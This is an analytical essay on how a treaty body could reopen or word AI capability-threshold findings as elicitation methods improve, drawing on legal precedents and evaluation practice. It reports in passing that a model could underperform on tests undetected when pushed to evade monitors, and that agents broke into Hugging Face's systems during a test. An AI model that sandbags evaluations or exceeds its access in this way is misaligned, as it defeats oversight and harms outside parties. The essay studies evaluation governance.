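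Mistakes in marking may not need revision. Tunisia also asked the International Court of Justice to correct an error in its 1982 judgment. The Court confirmed that it can correct slips in its judgments, normally without contested proceedings, but thought Tunisia's alleged error was too substantial to count as a slip. If a script had misread the experts' results and reported 4 hours as 40 minutes, a similar power would allow an immediate correction. It is less clear whether that power would cover a grader that rejected correct answers, because deciding which answers are correct can require judgement.

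A developer could also use Article 61 to seek revision of a finding that its model was above the threshold. It might discover, for instance, that the test questions had been in the model's training data and had inflated the score. But the developer chose the training data, and on the Tunisian standard it should have checked. A state that could not inspect the data would therefore have a better chance of reopening the finding than the company whose product is restricted.

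### How other courts word the rule

Other courts have changed almost every part of the formula. In an opinion at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, Judge Ouguergouz quotes the ICJ's clause beside the one in the European Court of Human Rights' rules. The European clause covers a fact that "might by its nature have a decisive influence" and that the applicant could not reasonably have known. The six months run from when the applicant learned of the fact, and there is no outer time limit.

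These small differences would help State A. The word "might" suits an estimate with wide error bars better than the ICJ's wording does. If the experts thought it 60% likely that the model's true horizon exceeded two hours, they could reasonably say that the new result might be decisive, but they would struggle to record as a fact that the horizon exceeded two hours. Under the European clause, the time limit also runs from the applicant's own discovery, so a state that learned of the result late would not lose its right because another government had kept the same result secret. The applicant's diligence still counts, though, so an evaluator who could easily have bought more tokens would have difficulty.

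The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has stricter time limits, requiring an applicant to file within three months of the discovery and five years of the decision. In July 2025 it dismissed a request for revision because the request raised old issues and showed no new, decisive fact. The case summary by GhaLII (2025), a legal database, lists abuse of post-judgment procedure among the issues and notes that the court ordered costs in favour of the other side. A treaty body worried about rivals who keep demanding retests could also order costs against them when their requests fail.

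The African Court's founding protocol has the most promising wording for AI capability findings. It allows that court to review a decision in the light of new evidence, whereas the ICJ's Statute requires a new fact. Honduras's objection would fail under such a clause, because a test result is plainly evidence.

### What a treaty would have to change

The requirement of a decisive discovery is worth keeping, though the other conditions need more work. With that requirement, the experts would not have to reopen a finding each time somebody raised a model's score by a few points. It would also protect the developer from the outcome Honduras feared, in which revision becomes "a habitual method of appeal".

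A treaty should refer to new evidence about the same checkpoint instead of a new fact, and name the result of a new elicitation method as one kind of evidence. It should also state whether an added ability counts. The ICJ's wording would mostly exclude added abilities, which suits a review of the January finding but not a decision about precautions in June. For revision to inform that decision, the drafter would have to drop the requirement that the ability existed when the experts ruled, and the procedure would then be closer to a fresh finding than to revision.

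The negligence condition should be dropped, at least where the only question is what precautions the model needs from now on. Courts use the condition to make parties bring their whole case the first time. The experts need a different incentive, because blocking the correction punishes the wrong people. They could, for example, have a duty to publish how far they raised the budget and whether the score was still rising. If the developer needs protection from penalties for the February release, the treaty can provide it directly without keeping the finding in place.

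The experts should also be able to act without waiting for a state to apply, and the developer's agreement should be enough to start a retest. The ICJ refuses revision by consent to protect the authority of its judgments, but an expert body has no similar reason to refuse a measurement that everybody wants. For the same reason, a six-month deadline for applications makes little sense when the evidence still holds after six months.

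The admissibility stage is a useful filter, but the experts should not have to establish the model's real ability before they agree to examine it. They could ask only whether the new result is credible, concerns the same weights and would change the finding if it held up. This check should take weeks. A full retest would then do what the ICJ's second stage does. Unlike the judges in 2003, who could not observe the river's past movement, the experts can run the model again.

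## How have tribunals and legislators dealt with science that changed after a decision?

Courts usually reopen a final decision because a document has turned up. *The Explosion and the Testimony*, a history of American claims against Germany over sabotage in the First World War, describes a message in an old magazine that a man named Hilken had made readable in 1917 by ironing the page. It referred to a past attack on a depot in Jersey City and included a request for $25,000 to help pay for another. The American lawyers used the message to get their case reopened, and in 1933 the commission hearing the claims held that it had "inherent power to reopen". The text had not changed since 1917, so the commission had only to decide whether the message was genuine and what it proved.

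Evidence from a better test method is harder to handle because it does not exist until somebody runs the test. Article 61 doesn't clearly cover such evidence, but tribunals and legislators have dealt with changing science in a dispute over smelter fumes, a trade dispute over hormones in beef, and a Texas law on criminal convictions.

### Final damages and adjustable limits

In 1930 a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, was releasing nearly 10,000 tons of sulphur a month. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley, crossed the US border about seven miles away, and damaged land in Washington State. In 1935 the two governments agreed to let a tribunal of three jurists, assisted by two scientists, settle the dispute. According to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), which contains both of the tribunal's awards, the jurists had to decide how much Canada owed and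 what limits the smelter should observe in future.

By early 1938 the tribunal was ready to rule on past damage but not on the smelter's future emissions. It told the governments that it considered the data "inadequate and unsatisfactory" for a permanent decision, and they gave it more time. In April 1938 it awarded the United States $78,000 for damage up to October 1937 and said it would not alter this decision later. For the emissions, it ordered an experiment lasting until October 1940. The two scientists directed the experiment, using measurements from balloons, aircraft and automatic gas recorders, and could change their instructions to the smelter at any time.

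When the case resumed, the United States asked the tribunal to reconsider the part of the 1938 decision that refused it $89,655 for the cost of investigating the fumes. It argued that the refusal rested on a misreading of the 1935 agreement. It did not dispute the $78,000 or offer any new science.

The tribunal held that the matter was *res judicata*. It could still revise the decision because it had not finished its work, but only for a good reason. The usual rules allowed revision for a decisive new fact but not for a mistake of law. Based on the precedents, the tribunal thought it could at most correct a "manifest" error, such as overlooking a relevant treaty. In one earlier case, an umpire had assumed that a man born in Mexico was a Mexican citizen, and changed his decision after being shown the Mexican law. The American complaint was about how to interpret an agreement, so the tribunal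 refused the request.

A manifest-error rule would do little to correct capability findings. It would cover a mistake in reporting a score, but probably not the experts' choice of a 2.5-million-token cap, because that was a judgement, even if a bad one. Most elicitation gaps come from choices like that.

The tribunal treated the emission limits differently. Its 1941 award set hourly maximums that varied with the season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. After the end of 1942, either government could ask to change them. If the other refused, each would appoint a scientist, and the two would have three months to agree. If they could not, they would bring in a third scientist and the three would decide by majority, or the third would decide alone if there was no majority. The process would take about six months even with disagreement at every step.

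The government requesting a change did not have to prove a new fact or a manifest error. The scientists could make whatever change they thought appropriate to prevent damage in Washington State, and their decision was final. The requesting government would normally pay for the process. But if the United States made the request and the scientists found that fumes had caused damage even though the smelter had stayed within the limits, Canada would pay.

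This arrangement suits the two-hour example. The experts could settle any penalty for the February release once, as with the $78,000, and revise the precautions from June onwards, as with the emission limits, without finding that anyone made a mistake in January.

The tribunal also ordered the smelter to keep emissions below the permitted maximum when prudent operation required it. The award provided for compensation if fumes caused damage despite full compliance, once the governments had agreed on how to handle claims. A treaty could similarly require a developer that learns of the 4-hour result to act on it at once, without waiting for the experts to withdraw their clearance.

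Parts of the arrangement would not work for AI. Recorders near the border measured sulphur dioxide automatically, so the governments had a good chance of noticing if the limits were too loose. A model's undiscovered ability leaves no such record until someone elicits or uses it. The award also allowed no requests for change during its first 21 months, which is a short wait for a smelter but could cover much of a leading model's useful life.

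One technical clause shows how the analogy can mislead. The tribunal defined its categories of turbulence by readings from a particular instrument, the Bridled Cup Turbulence Indicator, and required anyone who adopted a better instrument to calibrate it against the old one, so that the limits kept the same meaning. An expert body might similarly run an old and a new scaffold on the same models, which would help it track progress over time. But if it used the comparison to convert new scores back to the old scale, a result of 4 hours at 50 million tokens would become 40 minutes at 2.5 million, hiding the newly discovered capability. Unlike a better turbulence gauge, which doesn't change the air, a better elicitation method gives an attacker who uses it the extra capability.

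### How much new evidence is enough

In the hormones dispute, World Trade Organization (WTO) judges had to decide when evidence that had once been good enough stopped being so. The European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, had banned meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones. *United States* (2008), a ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body, recounts that the body had earlier found the ban unlawful because it did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The United States and Canada responded with trade sanctions. In 2003 the EC issued a new directive that kept the ban on one hormone and made the ban on the other five provisional. It then argued that the sanctions should end.

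For the five hormones, the EC relied on Article 5.7 of the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which governs food safety rules that affect trade. A state may adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7 when there isn't enough scientific evidence for an adequate risk assessment. The state must base the measure on the information available, look for more evidence, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

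International experts had already assessed all five hormones, and their work had led to international standards for four of them. The panel that first heard the dispute therefore required a "critical mass" of new evidence, enough to call into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge". It explained the term partly by referring to the amount of material needed to sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

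The Appellate Body rejected this test as too demanding. It described scientific change as ranging from small advances to rare "paradigm shifts" and found that the panel had in effect required a paradigm shift. In its view, a state may act provisionally when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. The new evidence need not replace the old evidence or prove that the product is dangerous.

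The Appellate Body also limited when a state can treat existing evidence as insufficient. The possibility of learning more is not enough by itself, because scientists can always do more research. A small advance or a scientific controversy is not enough either. The state also has to identify what is missing from the evidence.

The dispute included a close parallel to a new elicitation method. The international experts had relied on hormone measurements from an older blood test. In 1994 a team led by Klein published a test about 100 times more sensitive, which found much less of the sex hormone oestradiol in young children than the older test had. If children naturally have so little, a given residue in meat adds proportionately more. One scientist advising the panel called the new test a "quantum leap". Another, Boobis, objected that it had not been adequately validated, but accepted that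 the true levels in boys were probably lower than scientists had thought, though not as low as Klein's team had reported.

The panel dismissed the new test partly because of the doubts about validation and partly because it had measured only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have looked further into whether the result mattered for those five. It held that the panel had applied the wrong standard, regardless of whether the study was persuasive. It also found that the institutional affiliations of Boobis and another expert had compromised the panel's independence. A treaty body that asked only its January testers to judge the June result could expect a similar complaint.

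The Appellate Body's test fits elicitation better than Article 61 does. The Appellate Body asked whether new evidence puts into question "the relationship" between the existing evidence and the conclusions about risk. Similarly, the June result contradicts what people concluded from the January measurement but not the measurement itself, because the model would presumably still score about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens.

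The Appellate Body's test would also allow an earlier response. Suppose that in April another team ran the model with 10 million tokens and estimated 90 minutes, with the success rate still rising. That result would not be decisive under Article 61, but it could justify another look under the Appellate Body's test, because the January clearance made sense only if a run with 2.5 million tokens came fairly close to showing what the model could do. A new prompt that raised the estimate from 40 minutes to 45 would be too small an advance to count.

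Article 5.7, however, lets a state take a precaution and defend it before trade judges if another state objects, rather than reopening a judgment. An AI treaty could similarly let states restrict a model provisionally while experts retest it, but a state could also use that power to keep out a competitor's product. The duties to seek more evidence and review the measure are meant to prevent provisional restrictions from becoming permanent, but the review is due only within a "reasonable" time, which can be interpreted loosely. When the Appellate Body ruled in 2008, the EC's provisional ban was already five years old and the sensitive blood test was 14 years old. A five-year restriction on an AI model would in practice be permanent.

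### Convictions that relied on outdated science

In 2013, Texas enacted a law specifically to address changing science. *S.B. No. 344* added Article 11.073 to the state's Code of Criminal Procedure. The article concerns applications for a writ of habeas corpus, which a convicted person can use to challenge a conviction in court. It covers scientific evidence that was not available to the person at trial and evidence that contradicts the science the state relied on.

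Michael Morton's case was the main reason for the law, according to John T. Floyd's *Texas' Junk Science Law Needs Overhaul*, a commentary from a Texas law firm. Morton spent 25 years in prison for his wife's murder, partly because of misinterpreted forensic evidence, before DNA evidence cleared him.

The conditions for relief are narrower than the law's general scope suggests. The applicant must show that the new evidence was unavailable at trial because reasonable diligence would not have uncovered it. Someone whose lawyer failed to look for an available expert may therefore have difficulty, even if that expert would have contradicted the state's evidence. The applicant must also show that the evidence matters to the conviction. In 2023, Moody's *H.B. No. 205* proposed amending the part of the article that contains the diligence condition.

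The article also tells judges how to decide whether the evidence was discoverable. FindLaw's *Procedure related to certain scientific evidence* gives the wording, under which a court must consider whether any of these has changed since the trial:

- the field of scientific knowledge;
- the scientific knowledge of an expert who testified;
- the scientific method behind the evidence.

Each item on this list has a counterpart in model testing. The field changes when researchers show that hacking scores keep rising with larger token budgets. A tester's own knowledge changes when she learns that the harness was deleting the model's reasoning, even if other people already knew. The method changes when someone develops a new way of steering a model. Article 61 has no such list, so judges applying it would have to fit all three kinds of change under the word "fact".

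An application based on the 4-hour result might still fail, because running the same test for longer needed no new science. State A could reply, as under Article 61, that it had no access to the model before February. However, a judge must consider whether the science has changed but need not find that it has, so an applicant could in principle succeed for some other reason.

Texas also has a sensible way of handling repeated applications. For a first application, the court compares current science with the science at the time of the trial. For a later one, it compares current science with the science at the time of an earlier application. If an expert body followed the same rule and rejected State A's challenge in June, State A could return in December only by pointing to something that had changed since June. This would stop a rival from repeating the same complaint while still allowing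 a challenge based on a new discovery.

It is harder to judge how often the law works in practice. John T. Floyd's *Texas Court of Criminal Appeals Hot Over New Forensic Science Writ* (2016) uses the law to illustrate tension between the legislature and the courts. The defence firm's later commentary blames the Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, for the law's difficulties. The firm has an interest in easier appeals, and only a count of applications filed and granted would show whether the judges have been unusually strict. Still, there is a real risk that judges who care a lot about finality will narrow a generous law through their reading of words such as "diligence".

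The law is also available only to convicted people, so prosecutors cannot use new science to retry someone who has been acquitted. The developer of a model found to be above the threshold therefore most resembles the applicant, because better science might lift the restriction it faces. State A wants to reopen a clearance, which looks more like retrying an acquitted defendant.

The comparison with an acquittal would help developers, but it goes too far. Criminal law protects acquitted people from a second trial because it could put them in prison and the state has far more resources than they do. New precautions on a model do not punish anyone, and the developer may well know more about the model than the experts do. The comparison is much stronger if State A wants to penalise the developer for the February release.

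### The standards applied to the June result

The table shows how each rule would probably treat the 4-hour result if a treaty adopted it.

| Rule | Who decides | What it takes | The 4-hour result in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter, matters already settled | The same tribunal | A manifest error or, under the usual rules, a decisive new fact | Doubtful |
| Trail Smelter, emission limits | Two scientists, or three if they disagree | A change that would help prevent damage | Passes, after any waiting period |
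| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | The state taking the precaution, subject to review by trade judges | Credible evidence that the old evidence no longer supports the conclusion | Passes |
| Texas, Article 11.073 | The criminal courts | Science that reasonable diligence would not have found before trial, and that matters to the conviction | Depends on what the applicant could have found in January |

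The answers differ largely because the rules place the risk of uncertainty on different people. Under the Texas law, a conviction stands unless the prisoner can undermine it, so doubt about the new science works against the prisoner. Under Article 5.7, a state may protect its consumers while the science is unsettled, and exporters bear the cost in the meantime. When experts refuse to reopen a doubtful clearance, the possible victims of an attack bear the risk. The Article 5.7 standard therefore seems better for deciding whether to test a model again.

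This standard could be too easy to meet. Almost any new scaffold that produces a large gain casts some doubt on earlier tests, and there are too few skilled testers to investigate every credible doubt. The Appellate Body excluded small advances but did not say how large an advance must be. It also did not show how to apply the standard, because it found the facts too contested to decide whether the five bans were lawful. An expert body that borrowed the standard would have to work out from its own cases how much doubt is enough to reopen a finding.

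## Can a finding be worded so that it seldom needs reopening?

Whatever standard a treaty sets for reopening a finding, the experts will have to argue about it each time somebody elicits more capability from a model. They would argue less often if the January finding already allowed for such gains. They could state the exact conditions under which the finding holds, set a working limit well below the real threshold, or treat the model as over the threshold until they have good reason to think otherwise.

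### Stating the conditions

A conditional finding states the elicitation methods and budget under which it holds. In the two-hour example, the experts would write that the model managed tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and would make no claim about larger budgets. The January finding would then still hold after the June result, because the two describe different tests.

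*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) offers a useful list of what to record. It writes a measured score as

A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B)

Here A is the expected success rate, M the model and π the protocol, such as one long attempt or several short ones. D is the set of tasks, I the information available to the model, E the environment it works in, H the harness and B the budget. A score estimates A for that one combination, "rather than an intrinsic property of the model". The table lists these terms for the two-hour example, using AISI's set-up as a guide.

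| Item | Entry in the January finding |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact checkpoint and its reasoning setting |
| Protocol | Five attempts per task, with repeated answers allowed |
| Tasks | 71 hacking tasks, the longest about 12 hours |
| Information | The model learns whether each answer is right |
| Environment | Simulated systems with no active defenders |
| Harness | A simple scaffold, with a note on what it deletes |
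| Budget | 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
| Result | About 40 minutes at 80% success, still rising |

Small details in a finding can matter a good deal. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, average success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam between the first submission and the best result. If a finding omits the number of answers allowed, a later team could report a large apparent gain just by allowing more.

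The experts should also record how many tokens and how much money they actually used. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* treats its budgets as maximums and reports actual token use and cost separately, because a model may stop early. ARC Prize caps each run at $10,000 in its testing policy, but the GPT-6 Astra runs it published cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize may have made an exception or written the cap later, but either way, a reader who knew only the cap would be wrong about what the runs cost.

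### Reporting a curve

A single budget gives little idea of what would happen at a larger one, so AISI recommends reporting success as a curve against budget.

McFadyen and colleagues have a simple way to measure whether the curve is still rising when the test ends. Using S(t) for the success rate at budget t, they compare the rate at the cap with the rate at half the cap:

growth at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

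Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose the January model solved 40% of tasks with 1.25 million tokens and 44% with 2.5 million. Its growth is 4 / 0.30, or about 13 points. McFadyen and colleagues call growth below 1 point weak, so the experts would have had to report that this curve was still climbing steeply. The 1-point threshold is only a descriptive convention, so a treaty body would need to decide for itself how flat a curve must be.

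AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget grows. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve reliably enough to rule out luck, which for McFadyen and colleagues means succeeding in at least two separate attempts. A treaty could forbid the experts to call a model below threshold based on tests with a smaller budget.

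The January test would not have met an older rule of thumb. In an example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy, METR (2024) asks evaluators to allow computing worth at least twice what a person would charge for the task. If a skilled hacker charged $100 an hour, a two-hour task would call for at least $400. AISI's most expensive 50-million-token attempt cost less than $60, so a run of 2.5 million tokens fell far short.

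The experts could also record why failed attempts ended. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept repeating similar answers. On TerminalBench, when models were told whether their answers were right, 39% of failed attempts ran out of tokens. A model that runs out of tokens seems more likely to have ability the test missed than one that keeps repeating itself.

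A model that often runs out of tokens would not necessarily do better with a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), testers found that a model they called Model E hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed. But when they calculated its success rate at different token budgets, larger budgets brought almost no improvement. Model E seems to have spent its tokens without getting closer to a solution. A finding should therefore include both the number of attempts that ran out of tokens and the success rate at different budgets, which is better evidence of whether more tokens would help.

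### Publishing two results

A curve shows the effect of more tokens but not of a better harness. When ARC Prize's two harnesses gave GPT-6 Astra very different scores, ARC Prize kept both, and it now reports them on its leaderboard with a label for each. It explains that the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

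ARC Prize also publishes each model's configuration, including reasoning levels and token limits, and replays of its games. If it leaves out a reasoning level because the runs kept failing, it says so. An expert body could adopt most of these practices directly, but ARC Prize bases each published score on a single run, which leaves too much to chance when a model is close to a legal threshold.

When both results are labelled, nobody has to withdraw the lower one when the higher one appears. But a treaty still has to specify which result triggers its obligations. For a safety threshold, it should normally be the higher one, provided the method used to get it reveals the model's ability and a plausible attacker could use that method.

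### When a conditional finding looks like a clearance

The main weakness of a conditional finding is that people may ignore its conditions. The *Frontier Lag* audit found that even researchers writing for other researchers often generalise beyond the model they tested. A company advertising a cleared model has even less reason to mention that the experts stopped at 2.5 million tokens.

The conditions also don't restrain an attacker. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could perhaps enforce the condition by limiting each customer to 2.5 million tokens per task, though a determined customer might open several accounts or split up the work. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can enforce a limit.

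So the experts should begin with the attackers they are worried about. McFadyen and colleagues recommend choosing test conditions to fit the evaluation's goals, or the setting or actor it is meant to represent. They point out that large budgets show what well-funded actors could achieve, while small ones show what people with less money could. If the treaty is meant to cover a criminal who can spend $60 on each task, a finding that covers only $3 worth of tokens does not show what that criminal could do, however carefully the experts word it.

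The experts could state how many tokens they tested and the price on that date, rather than only a dollar budget. AISI notes that falling token prices make large budgets more accessible over time. For example, $60 that buys 50 million tokens today would buy 100 million once the price halves. With the token count and the price, the experts could also calculate when a budget they did not test would come within an ordinary criminal's means.

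A conditional finding can't cover a condition that nobody thought to list. For example, an expert who didn't know that a harness deleted the model's reasoning would not have recorded the deletion. Publishing the harness would help, since outsiders could then look for the fault.

### Leaving a safety margin

A safety margin allows for later gains by setting the working limit below the real threshold. METR's protocol takes a similar approach, in which evaluators raise a model's measured score to allow for improvements that could follow before comparing it with the threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision being made. Before a developer publishes weights, for example, evaluators should allow for fine-tuning by other people.

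It is hard to know how much to add. In METR's experiments from that period, which tested agents built on GPT-4 on a varied set of moderately easy tasks, OpenAI's post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's further work on prompts, tools and ways of choosing among possible actions raised it only to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it was hard to get dramatically more out of a model that had already been competently trained as an agent, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

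In 2024, it was reasonable to expect little gain from a larger token budget. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, and according to its protocol, agents generally did not make good use of much more computing. AISI has since found models still improving on hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, a hundred times as many. The 2024 conclusion about scaffolds has held up better, since METR's 2026 comparison found that commercial products did no better than its plain scaffolds. A margin based on the 2024 results would have been about right for a new scaffold but much too small for a larger token budget.

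Suppose that the experts now assume later methods may multiply a model's time horizon by six, as the larger budget did in the two-hour example. The working limit is then

120 minutes / 6 = 20 minutes

The model that measured 40 minutes in January would be over the limit, and the developer would have to take precautions before its February release. A margin of three would have been just enough.

The size of the drawback depends on how much each model would gain from better elicitation. This table shows the effect of a 20-minute limit if nobody can multiply the model's time horizon by more than the stated factor.

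| True gain | Restricted, though it never reaches two hours | Cleared, though it can reach two hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Models measured at 20 minutes to 2 hours | None |
| 2 times | Models measured at 20 minutes to 1 hour | None |
| 6 times | None | None |
| 10 times | None | Models measured at 12 to 20 minutes |

The false alarms could affect a whole generation of models. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Dividing the limit by six lowers it by log₂ 6, or about 2.6 doublings, so leading models would reach it roughly a year earlier. The extra year is useful protection if a model really does gain a factor of six, but if it gains nothing, its developer faces unnecessary restrictions.

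Using the same margin for every subject would also work badly, since larger budgets helped a lot in mathematics and hardly at all on medical questions. Even within mathematics, McFadyen and colleagues found that the spread in gains across models was almost as large as the average gain, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. They also report the gains in percentage points, which evaluators cannot convert into a multiple of a time horizon without knowing how hard the tasks are.

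Developers have not solved this problem either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company as saying it may test more often, or change its alert threshold, if progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". The review scores the company 25% for its explanation of how it allows for improvements after training, because the company does not say which improvements it considered or how it forecast them. The review also notes that such gains are easier to scale up in reasoning models, where users can often get more capability by using more computing.

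Another idea is to base the limit on a measurement that prompting and scaffolds can't change. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI has proposed limits on future systems that are based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next text, together with other evaluations. A new harness wouldn't change a model's perplexity, so a finding based on perplexity would rarely need reopening. But for the same reason, perplexity leaves out the gains that matter here. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

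A margin is most useful for gains that nobody can test yet, and is a poor substitute for a test the experts could run today. Here they could have measured the effect of 50 million tokens for a few thousand dollars, and would then have needed a margin only for unfamiliar methods. METR suggests that a month of serious effort by one team is moderately good evidence that others won't find huge gains without a large effort of their own. It adds that the team might miss an easy trick, and that later progress across the field might make improvements much easier. No one has measured how often either happens, so the size of even this smaller margin would be a guess.

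### Treating doubt as a crossing

The experts could apply the treaty's duties whenever they have real doubt about whether a model is below the threshold, instead of guessing how far it might improve. METR's protocol contains a narrow version of this rule. Evaluators calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of scores that chance variation in the test makes plausible. If the range includes the threshold, they either treat the model as over the threshold or repeat the tests until the range excludes it, correcting for the bias of stopping once they get the result they want.

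This rule would not have caught the January model if its interval ran from, say, 25 to 65 minutes. Repeating a test narrows the interval but doesn't correct for a budget that was too small. The experts also need to count a rising curve as a source of doubt.

OpenAI applied a broader version to its model Astra in 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

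On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra was at this level. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), while the question was open OpenAI began isolating test environments, restricting network access and strengthening the protection of the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

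On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as "preliminary", and OpenAI kept testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this test and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra then broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath.

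On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released the model two days later but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

If OpenAI had called Astra below Critical on 7 August because nobody had yet proved otherwise, it would have had to reverse the finding 25 days later. Instead, while it was still unsure, it treated Astra as having crossed the threshold, so it applied precautions at once and had no finding to reverse. OpenAI also based its second announcement on different kinds of evidence, rather than only rerunning the original tests until it was sure.

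The drawbacks are harder to assess. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during an earlier test that did not involve Astra. It restarted its largest delayed run on 28 August, before it had confirmed that Astra was Critical. Not all of the delay can therefore be attributed to doubt about Astra's abilities.

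OpenAI was also judging its own model under its own rules and decided that the safeguards were good enough for release, whereas a treaty body would face developers who disagreed with it. Because OpenAI's suspicion turned out to be right, Astra provides no evidence about how often such a rule would restrict a harmless model.

### When most models are in doubt

A rule that counts a model as over the threshold whenever there is doubt could soon cover almost every leading model. All ten models on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at the largest budget. If that alone counted as doubt, the experts could not have cleared any of them against a threshold the models might plausibly reach.

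Sandbagging makes the problem worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected. That finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's alignment tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Still, an expert could never remove every doubt about a model like this.

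According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra, a much cheaper OpenAI model, had reached the Critical level by late October, less than two months after Astra. OpenAI's example of a job for Terra is entering invoice details into accounting software. Customers doing this kind of work have little use for controls designed to stop attacks on hardened systems.

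Terra also shows that crossing a threshold need not keep a model off the market. OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, with the protections it had built for Astra. When OpenAI announced those protections, it warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers, but this is a much smaller burden than a ban. A treaty can tolerate more false alarms when the duties that follow from doubt are milder.

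The experts would also need to limit what counts as doubt. They could require a specific reason, such as a score that is still rising steeply at the token cap, a failed check of the harness, or a score close to the threshold. A general worry that someone might invent a better method would not be enough. A small model that solves almost nothing and gains nothing from more tokens would then pass, even though nobody could prove it had no hidden ability.

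### The January finding, reworded

In the two-hour example, the experts might have written: "This checkpoint reached about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its success rate was still rising by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. We did not test larger budgets or fine-tuning, and we cannot rule out two hours."

If the rule had treated such doubt as a crossing, the developer would have had to take precautions in January or pay for a better test. It would have had good reason to choose the test, which would have cost about $3,500 and revealed the 4-hour result before the February release. If the result had instead stayed near 40 minutes at 50 million tokens, and the curve had flattened, the experts could have cleared the model with much more confidence.

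Better wording would help much less with methods that did not exist in January. Suppose a model is measured at 10 minutes, its curve is flat, and three scaffolds give the same result. It is under the 20-minute limit, and the experts have no specific reason for doubt. A technique invented in March could still take it past two hours, and the experts would not know unless somebody tried it.

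## Should findings expire and be renewed on a schedule?

A below-threshold finding can go out of date however carefully the experts word it, because no wording covers techniques invented later. An expiry date would make the experts look again even if nobody had complained. Many countries require cars to be inspected every year or two, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, because cars wear out. A model's weights stay the same, but it needs retesting because people may have found new ways to use it, so the timing of a new test should depend on how quickly they find them.

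### What should set off a new test

The simplest trigger is a fixed interval. If findings lasted six months, the January clearance in the two-hour example would lapse in July unless the experts renewed it. The developer could plan for that date, and outsiders could easily check whether the experts had kept to it. But the date would not depend on new discoveries. The 4-hour result appeared in June, so the experts would return a month late under a six-month term and seven months late under a twelve-month term.

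A treaty could instead require a new test after a measured change in something that tends to raise capability, such as the compute used for further training, the tools a model can use, or its usual token budget.

Training compute is an awkward trigger because new training produces a new checkpoint, which strictly needs its own finding. Developers update their models often, though, and a full test of every small update would be impractical. A treaty could let an updated model keep its predecessor's finding until the extra training reached a stated amount. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a looser rule of this kind. A model that the company fine-tunes or distils from one below its High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. (Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger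 one.)

Small updates may become harder to tell apart. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses continual learning, in which a model's weights would keep changing as it gained new knowledge. The experts would then have no fixed checkpoint to clear, and could only measure how much the model had changed from the version they tested.

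The token budget is a better trigger for the two-hour example. If the treaty required a new test once evaluators commonly used four times the budget behind a finding, the 40-minute estimate would lapse when 10-million-token tests became common. If they were already common in January, the estimate would lapse immediately, which seems right for a finding based on an outdated budget.

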